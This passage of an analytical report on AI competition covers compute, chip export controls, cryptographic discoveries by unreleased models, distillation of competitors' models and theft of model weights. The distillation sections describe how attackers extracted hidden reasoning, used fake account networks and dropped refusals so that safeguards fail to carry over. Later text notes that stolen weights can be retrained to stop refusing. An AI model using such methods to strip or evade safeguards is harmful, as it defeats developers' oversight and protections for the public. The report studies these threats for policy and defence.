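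In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had "separately found" the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. If so, independent rediscovery had already happened by the time the public learned of the weaknesses. The companies are withholding the discovery dates, so outsiders cannot calculate the time between the two discoveries. Because both companies had similar tools and an obvious target, their case is weak evidence of how soon a laboratory with less capable models would find the same weaknesses.

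Reports conflict on what the government asked for. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cited two unnamed sources who said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for such work and a "first look" at significant findings. VandeHei also reported a request to pause but was unsure whether every company had complied. The joint statement did not mention a pause, and *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing the reports.

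The government and the companies have kept the method secret, but the public now knows that such a discovery is possible and may know part of the idea behind it. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, with ordinary computers. A source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that one such curve was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone can read the traffic. Both could be wrong, but it is hard to tell people which algorithms to replace without hinting at which ones are weak.

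Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues that we cannot assume mathematical findings will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it. Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

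The history supports them on the outcome, but the delay has varied from 130 days for reasoning models to nearly seven years for Ellis's idea. AI probably shortens the delay. Cocks's insight depended on a particular person hearing about a particular problem. When a general-purpose model finds a weakness, anyone with an equally capable model and enough computing power can give it the same problem, so the finding may stay exclusive for little longer than the model does.

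### What a short head start can buy

Even temporary secrecy can be useful. In 1974 IBM's designers of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for US government and commercial use, knew of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They built the cipher to resist it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the attack secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990. By then the standard had been safe from it for more than a decade. Other designers had no warning, and the attack broke some of their ciphers.

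The trade-off is easy to put in numbers. Let R be the time that users need to repair their systems and L the time before an adversary rediscovers the weakness, both counted from the discovery. If the finders keep it secret, users are exposed for:

max(0, R − L)

If the finders publish at once, and attackers can use the result immediately, users are exposed for the whole repair time, R. Suppose repairs take ten months and rediscovery takes six. Secrecy then cuts the exposure from ten months to four. But secrecy can also slow repairs, because people can't tell what to fix first without knowing what is broken. If repairs take 18 months as a result, users are exposed for 12, two months longer than if the finders had published at once. This is why it matters that, as Soghoian complains, NIST, the US agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, has not named the affected algorithms.

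Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. If the discoveries date from August 2026, which is only a guess, R is up to ten months. The best estimate of L starts from open-weight models' lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks. The discoveries came from unreleased models, so a rival has further to go, and L may be closer to R than that lag suggests. These two companies could well finish in time, but most organisations will take much longer. NIST's earlier draft timetable allowed some of the older algorithms until 2035, though NIST is now preparing a faster one.

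Even a quick repair protects only new messages. An adversary that has recorded encrypted traffic can keep it and read it once the adversary finds the attack, however long that takes.

Goldwasser accepts much of the case for secrecy. She supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess a weakness and fix it, but objects to slowing the research itself. A pause does offer some protection against espionage, because spies cannot steal a result nobody has found, and VandeHei reported that officials feared Chinese theft. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the government is right to make such decisions about code-breaking research. But a pause does not slow a rival doing its own research, and it delays the discovery of weaknesses that defenders could be repairing. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. That is a little under a third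 of a cyber lead of six to seven months, and about two-thirds of the 90-day lead that the same source mentioned for Chinese models in general.

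## Computing power as a barrier to catching up

A rival that knows exactly how to build a frontier model still needs the chips to do it, and this is the strongest reason to think exclusive access could last. Ideas and files cost almost nothing to copy, but a second data centre costs about as much as the first. It also needs its own power supply and contains equipment that a government can stop at a border. If progress at the frontier depends mainly on ever more computing power (compute), the developer with the most compute could remain the only one at the frontier even after its methods had spread.

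### Training, running and experimenting

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation.

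A model needs computing power for as long as people use it, not only during training. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Processing 6 trillion tokens with Llama 2 would take as much computing power as Meta used to train it. Heavily used models reach that volume quickly. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day across all its models.

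Developers also need compute for experiments, most of which customers never see. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on research compute in 2025 and Anthropic spent $4.1 billion. At each company, that was more than ten times the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models it released that year. The spending figures come from company statements and press reports, and most of the training costs are low-confidence estimates, but a factor of ten leaves a lot of room for error. Some of the research spending will also have gone into models released later or never.

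A developer trying to catch up can skip the failed experiments if it learns how the leading model was trained, and can also skip the training run if it gets the model's weights. It still needs chips to run the model, whether its own or someone else's.

### Weights without enough chips

Suppose the ministry from the earlier examples downloads a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need ten chips. Sixteen chips, or two standard servers, leave room for the text the model is working on. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 per B300 per hour in late November. At that price, the ministry would pay about $115 an hour, or $1 million a year.

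Now suppose that sixteen chips can serve 100 AI agents at once, each on its own task. The real number depends heavily on the length of the tasks and the speed required. The ministry wants 10,000 agents to spend four days searching the country's critical software for flaws. That takes 1,600 chips and costs about $1.1 million. With only its original sixteen chips, the ministry would pay the same total, but the search would take 400 days.

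Getting 1,600 chips at the same time is a bigger obstacle than paying for them. This barely affects a company that can rent from a host like Fireworks, but it does affect a ministry that must keep the work on its own classified network, or a buyer that export rules shut out of the large data centres. For them, the 400-day search is more than three times as long as the general lag of about four months, and a competitor may have finished the same search in a week.

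This barrier falls over time for any fixed level of capability. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of running a model of a given quality fell by about 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026, almost entirely because new models did the same work more cheaply.

### The "secret sauce" study

Whether a follower can build a good model without the leader's compute depends on how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from know-how. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this split for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by scores, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated training compute with the formula above, taking token counts from developers' publications where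 possible and from outside estimates for 16 models, including large closed ones.

They then fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to it, which would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The period effect measures algorithmic progress shared across developers since 2022–23. The company effect, or "secret sauce", is how much better a company's models score than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

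Any of these effects can be turned into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute multiplier = 10^(effect / 0.79)

In late 2024 and early 2025, developers needed 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score than in the first period. This multiplier comes from a period effect of 0.69. DeepSeek's company multiplier is 2.3 and Microsoft's is about 60.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, company technique 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Even within one company, and after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, so companies evidently have trouble repeating their own best work.

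Compute matters far more at the frontier. The table breaks down two changes in log-odds. The first is the improvement in the best model, from Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%). The second is the change from the first model to pass 15%, Google's Flan UL2, to the smallest model from a major developer that later passed that score, Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Source of change | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
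|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, and that growth alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

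The second column shows almost the reverse. Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Flan UL2 with about a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and company technique contributed about equally to that reduction. With small developers included, the compute needed to score above 15% fell nearly 8,000-fold.

The frontier result depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, but even if OpenAI used only a tenth of that amount, compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, and compute remained the main factor.

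The estimates of company technique are so imprecise for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that matter most here, that the true effect could be zero or very large. The company effect also includes any benefit from training on a stronger model's answers, so some of the "secret sauce" may come from other companies' models. The main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1. When they were added, frontier progress appeared less dependent on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so the study covers very little of the period in which reasoning models became dominant.

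### Why the gap shrank anyway

Zhang and colleagues found that open-weight models have moved closer to the frontier, though they might be expected to fall further behind if compute drives the frontier and followers have less of it. They combined benchmark results into a single capability scale, measured in standard deviations across models on sale. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. The frontier rose by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so the gap shrank from roughly nine months of progress to four and a half, close to the other estimates for early 2026.

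Both findings can be true because the leader has to reach a level that nobody has reached, while the follower is aiming at one the leader reached some months ago. Reaching a new level has so far mostly taken more compute. By the time the follower reaches the older level, that level is below the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues found the big gains in efficiency. Compute therefore helps a developer stay ahead much more than it helps it remain the only one at any particular level.

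Followers also buy more chips. In the regression, a tenfold advantage in compute corresponds to a 0.79 increase in log-odds at any scale, so a 5,000-fold increase in frontier compute doesn't widen the gap if followers' compute grows as fast.

Shared progress probably can't explain the whole catch-up, though. A 7.5-fold reduction in compute, spread evenly over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods, is about a third less compute every four months. The regression puts nearly all of the gain before mid-2024, so even this rate may be too high. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need a further six- to sevenfold reduction, which might come from better techniques of its own or from distillation.

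Buyers have treated the newcomers as substitutes. Zhang and colleagues followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the share it lost over the first year. These customers can switch unusually easily, and a ministry that has to get each model approved for a classified network would switch much more slowly.

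### Chip controls

If a shortage of compute holds followers back, a government can try to prolong the leaders' exclusive access by making the shortage worse. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it has not tried to cut China off completely. Under conditions published in January (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter can get a licence to send some advanced chips there if it ships less than half as much of the product to China and Macau as to American users. An independent laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

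Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips in a third country instead of importing them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule in November to prevent this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

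The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's older H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The sixteen chips in the ministry example would fall far below it and the 1,600 far above it. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips abroad to run a few copies of a large model, but not enough to train a frontier one. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

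The same rule removed a separate export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. American policy now focuses on chips.

Early reports suggest the controls could slow Moonshot down. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases, and people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects this to become twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Longer gaps would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If every Moonshot model were two months behind at release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, and no other open-weight developer filled the gaps, the best downloadable model would be five months behind on average with releases every six months, and eight months behind with releases every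 twelve. In practice, other developers would fill some of the gaps, but with less compute, Moonshot's models would probably also be more than two months behind at release.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said that American developers' safeguards against distillation had helped delay it, and that the new chip rule could push it into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 performs like a model with two to three trillion. If so, this is the kind of efficiency gain that Mertens and colleagues found below the frontier. Chip controls give Chinese developers a strong reason to look for more such gains.

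Smuggling could undermine the rule, but it is hard to say by how much. BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users. The choice of countries shows where officials suspect chips are being diverted, but not how many get through. Some known cases involve renting. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. Whether such arrangements were legal before November is in dispute, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position on earlier deployments contestable.

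Smuggling chips is also harder to scale up than stealing weights, because every chip has to cross the border. Sixteen smuggled chips would be enough to run a copy of a very large model, but training a frontier model takes many thousands in one place, with enough electricity to power them, and a site like that is much harder to hide.

### Whether AI-assisted research will widen leads

So far the leader and its followers have mostly relied on human researchers. If AI models take over more of the research, the leader can use its best model to build the next one, while its rivals have to use weaker models. Its lead in one generation of models might then help it lead in the next.

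AI assistance lengthens the follower's lag only if it speeds up the leader considerably more than the follower. Suppose the leader is four months ahead at the old pace of research. If AI doubles everyone's pace, the follower covers that distance in two months, so the lag halves. If instead the leader works at twice the old pace and the follower at one and a half times, then after a year the leader is ahead by ten months of old-pace progress, which the follower needs nearly seven months to cover.

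The leader may well stay ahead. As Mills reported, Anthropic and OpenAI have models far stronger than any they sell, so their researchers can use tools that nobody else has. The two companies also have more chips than their rivals to run AI agents that do research and the experiments those agents propose. Even if a rival had an identical model, a leader running 10,000 agents to the rival's 100 would have a large advantage.

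Money could reinforce this, because the leader can spend its extra revenue on compute. In Zhang and colleagues' model of the market, a developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of otherwise equal rivals raises its market share from 27% to 46%, and one that falls 0.3 behind drops to 14%. In their data, gaps between developers and the leading group were also very persistent. On average, a gap was 1.05 times as large six months later, though the margin of error includes no change.

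But the same data show individual leads shrinking. Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 occasions between March 2024 and October 2026 when a developer's own release moved it sharply up relative to the leading five. The resulting lead averaged 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The leading developers seem to have kept their positions by making new gains before the old ones faded.

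Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model from each. It took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview across several benchmarks, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The trend rests on only three eras, and the result depends on the starting model chosen. Matching GPT-5.2, the other closed leader at the start of the latest era, took six months. They also describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each era and the others then work out how it did so. AI-run research could start another era, with a new jump.

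These figures, too, leave out the time that developers hold models back before release. Cloutier and colleagues considered this in August, three months before Mills's report on unreleased models came out, and thought it unlikely to explain the trend. OpenAI had held GPT-4 for 218 days after training it, while Cloutier and colleagues estimated that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5.

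The released models of 2026 therefore give little support to the idea that leads are widening. METR's short doubling time doesn't settle the matter, because followers could be progressing just as fast as the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, which suggests that the gap between those two companies isn't widening either. The gap between them and everyone else could still be growing. It would appear first in models that only their own staff can use, and outsiders couldn't measure it until the companies released one of them.

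## Copying a model through its answers

A follower that is short of computing power can save some of it by distilling the leader's model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, but American developers and officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling competitors' models without permission on an enormous scale.

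### How a student model learns

A company that wants its model to get better at fixing software might collect 100,000 bug reports with the faulty code, send each one to the teacher and record the answer. It can run the corrected programs and throw out those that still fail. Then it trains the student on the rest, adjusting the weights so that the student, given the same bug report, becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

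The training objective depends on how much the company can see. At each position in an answer, the teacher has a probability p(v) for every possible next token v, and the student has its own probability q(v). A company that can see all the teacher's probabilities can train the student to minimise:

loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and training adds up the results for every position. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

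Customers of a hosted model usually receive only text. They see the one token y that the teacher produced at each position, so the objective becomes:

loss = −ln q(y)

To complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. With the full probabilities, the student's loss is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.08 × 1.20 + 0.02 × 1.61, or 0.75, and it falls to 0.38 when the student matches the teacher. With text alone, the company will probably see "Canberra", for a loss of 0.69, and learn nothing about the other two cities. If it repeated the prompt, Sydney would come up about 8 times in 100. The student can therefore learn the same probabilities from text, but only with many more queries.

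A stronger model can also set tasks for a weaker one and grade its answers. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems whose answers a program could check, but no program can reliably grade a legal memo. The stronger model can score the memo, and the weaker one can train on those scores.

Distillation produces a different model that imitates the teacher on the kinds of prompt the distiller collected. It does not provide the teacher's weights, which would let a thief run the exact model at once. Distillation also differs from ordinary training on published text because the distiller queries the teacher. The web contains a lot of text written by AI models, so any developer that trains on web pages picks some of it up without querying anyone's model.

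### What transfers and what does not

Distillation works best on a student that is already capable. DeepSeek showed this in its R1 paper by training open-weight Qwen models of several sizes on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On the AIME contest problems, the student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% and the one with 32 billion scored 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples scored only 47%.

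The student can't skip its basic training either, because the teacher's answers contain too little text to replace it. In its first detailed accusation, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges. At 2,000 tokens per answer, they would contain 32 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 on more than 60 times as many.

The most useful thing to copy is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许超 (Xu Chao) on a Chinese financial news site, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, so hiding the full reasoning made the copy worse but still left it good.

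Better reasoning also helps a distilled model with subjects the distiller never asked about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject.

The teacher's safeguards do not transfer to the student, because a distiller has an incentive to keep the answers in which the teacher helped and discard the refusals, which leaves the student few examples of refusing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A less capable copy might still be good enough for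 a ministry that wants to avoid a developer's prohibitions.

### The reported campaigns

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report added more companies and much larger numbers. All the figures below are minimums.

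| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic had first accused Alibaba publicly in June. At that time, the count was 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

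The companies mostly reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts, so closing a single account achieved little. The companies sought similar abilities, chiefly reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which a company can use for distillation without prompting the model itself.

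The table doesn't show how many training examples each company obtained. Anthropic found that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service then might have been testing Claude, which is a good reason to test downloaded weights instead.

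Other American developers have made similar complaints. In February, OpenAI told members of Congress it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, Defense One (2026) reported. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and it has argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls, which it already supported. In September the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) backed the main accusation in a joint advisory on distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew.

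One source partly blamed the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 on safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the delay. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease over China's progress, especially its open-source models.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

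The three agencies called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence shows that the companies valued the answers, but it doesn't show how much worse their own models would have been without them. The agencies also listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although R1 came out in January 2025, months before either was released. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they can't explain how the original R1 caught up with o1. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company.

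A company cannot start distilling a public model before its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1's score 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached it, which is long enough to collect answers and run a last round of training. Companies can also switch quickly to distilling a newer model. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But 64 days is probably too short to also train a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro from scratch, so Moonshot must have done most of the work before it could collect any answers from Fable 5.1.

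GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that could build working browser exploits, was also developed partly through distillation. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. Restricting access apparently prevented direct copying of those models, but Z.ai still developed strong abilities of the same kind using models it could reach.

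Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better defences now allow a partial test of this claim. Before the new chip rule, Z.ai still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, so the safeguards had delayed it by no more than a month or two at that point. This evidence is one anonymous account of one model, and the chip rule will make later delays harder to interpret.

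Estimates also differ because people compare distillation with different alternatives. A strong teacher's answers are worth a great deal compared with no further training. But a company that lost access to Claude would recover some of the loss by doing more reinforcement learning of its own, hiring experts to write examples or distilling an open-weight model. Distillation probably saves followers between one and a few months per model, and they would still catch up without it, though later and at greater cost.

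### Defences and their cost to honest users

Developers have concentrated on hiding their models' reasoning. Claude now gives customers a summary of it. Anthropic has also introduced "preserved thinking", which stops customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation, because attackers used such changes to extract the hidden text. OpenAI has adopted similar limits. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

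Anthropic also looks for groups of accounts acting together and makes some users verify their identity. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that its new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Even a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the student model is trained further.

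Filtering out attacks also hurts some honest customers. According to Xu, Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but harmless requests far outnumber attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and the filter catches every attack, a 0.1% error rate means about half the blocked requests are harmless. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by filters this accurate, so some honest customers pay for answers they never get.

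Preserved thinking has forced some developers to rewrite their software. Anthropic at first applied it only to new accounts that connect software directly to its models, but applies it to all such accounts with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. O'Shei objects that customers need the reasoning to supervise AI agents, because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, a customer may discover the mistake only after the agent has deleted something.

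The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. An honest user who triggered this measure would get a worse answer without knowing why. Anthropic has already had trouble with a hidden safeguard in Fable 5. The model notified users when it passed a suspected distillation request to a weaker model, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement omitted a separate safeguard, aimed at the development of frontier models. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised in June for making "the wrong trade-off" and said users would see that safeguard too.

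Protecting a model against distillation also costs the developer revenue, because distillers are paying customers. According to Xu, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, and it worries that attackers will move to models with weaker protection. Z.ai did so when it switched from Fable to another company's model.

### What the law can do

Companies that use Claude through false accounts break Anthropic's terms of service and its regional restrictions. Anthropic can close the accounts, and it could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to prove who was behind the false names and enforce any judgment abroad. A company that only bought transcripts may never have agreed to the terms.

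Ownership of a model's answers is also uncertain. US copyright protects human authorship, so text that a model wrote by itself may have no copyright owner, and developers' terms commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the output. Developers that trained their own models on other people's books and websites cannot easily complain about copying. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as partly about where "industry standard practice begins".

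The US government has done more to prepare penalties for this kind of copying than to impose them. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security, the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible, and would create a public list of them. Officials would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign companies. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

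The next day Kratsios issued a memo that promised to share information with American developers and "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable. A Lawfare article questioned whether this would frighten Chinese laboratories. Sharing information among developers is also difficult because they are competitors and are unsure what antitrust law lets them tell one another. An article in Just Security recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassure them, as the agencies did for cybersecurity information in 2014.

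Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reported on 18 June that the White House had held back from adding DeepSeek to the Entity List for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services. It wanted to avoid raising tensions before President Trump met Xi Jinping. By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

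Penalties would hurt some American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Penalties would also do little about copying that has already happened. Just Security cites research suggesting that abilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through published weights and techniques, a spread that sanctions on named companies cannot easily stop.

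## Theft and leaks of model weights and trade secrets

A thief who copies the weights gets the leader's actual model with all its abilities, whereas a follower that distils the model gets only an imitation, and the leader can try to block it while it collects answers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the founding study of how to prevent such theft. RAND concentrates on weights because they are the product of all a developer's spending on data, computing power and research. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only chips and the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation that uses the weights), and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

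### What each kind of theft is worth

Suppose a foreign agency steals the weights of the model in the ministry example. The agency can train the model further until it stops refusing requests. The developer can't see the agency's prompts or cut off its access by closing an account. The developer can't monitor the ministry's classified copy either, but it knows the ministry has one and can decline to supply the next version. It may never learn that the agency has a copy.

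A stolen model is harder to shut down if the thief owns the computers it runs on. The NTIA, a US telecommunications policy agency, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as take-down requests work. A criminal gang that rented sixteen chips to run a stolen model could lose access to them if the hosting company found out, but a state with its own data centre would not face that risk.

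A thief who has the weights can also bypass the defences against distillation. They can read the model's full reasoning and every token probability, and generate as many training examples as their own chips allow.

Stolen weights lose their value quickly. If open-weight models are four months behind, a thief who takes a model one month after its release gains about three months over someone who waits for a free equivalent. A thief who takes it before release gains more. Training methods can stay useful for longer. A technique that halves the computing power needed for a given result is worth as much to a rival as doubling its chips, and it may also work for the rival's next model.

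| What the thief takes | What the thief gains | What the thief still needs | Whether the owner can undo the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The complete model | Chips to run it | No |
| Source code and training methods | Help in building similar models, including later ones | Data, chips, skilled staff and months of training | No |
| Chip or data-centre designs | Better computing hardware, eventually | Factories, suppliers and a lot of time | No |
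| A customer's login | Use of the hosted model, usually with its safeguards | Very little | Yes, by cancelling the login |
| An employee's login | Whatever that employee can reach | Often further break-ins to reach the weights | Only for files the thief has not yet copied |

The methods may be worth more than the weights to a rival with plenty of chips and good researchers, but a group that could never train a frontier model has much more to gain from the weights.

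Methods are also harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few closely guarded machines, but its researchers need to know the methods to do their jobs. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some methods away.

### RAND's security levels

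RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against real systems of some kind. It sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers that it should probably stop |
|---|---|
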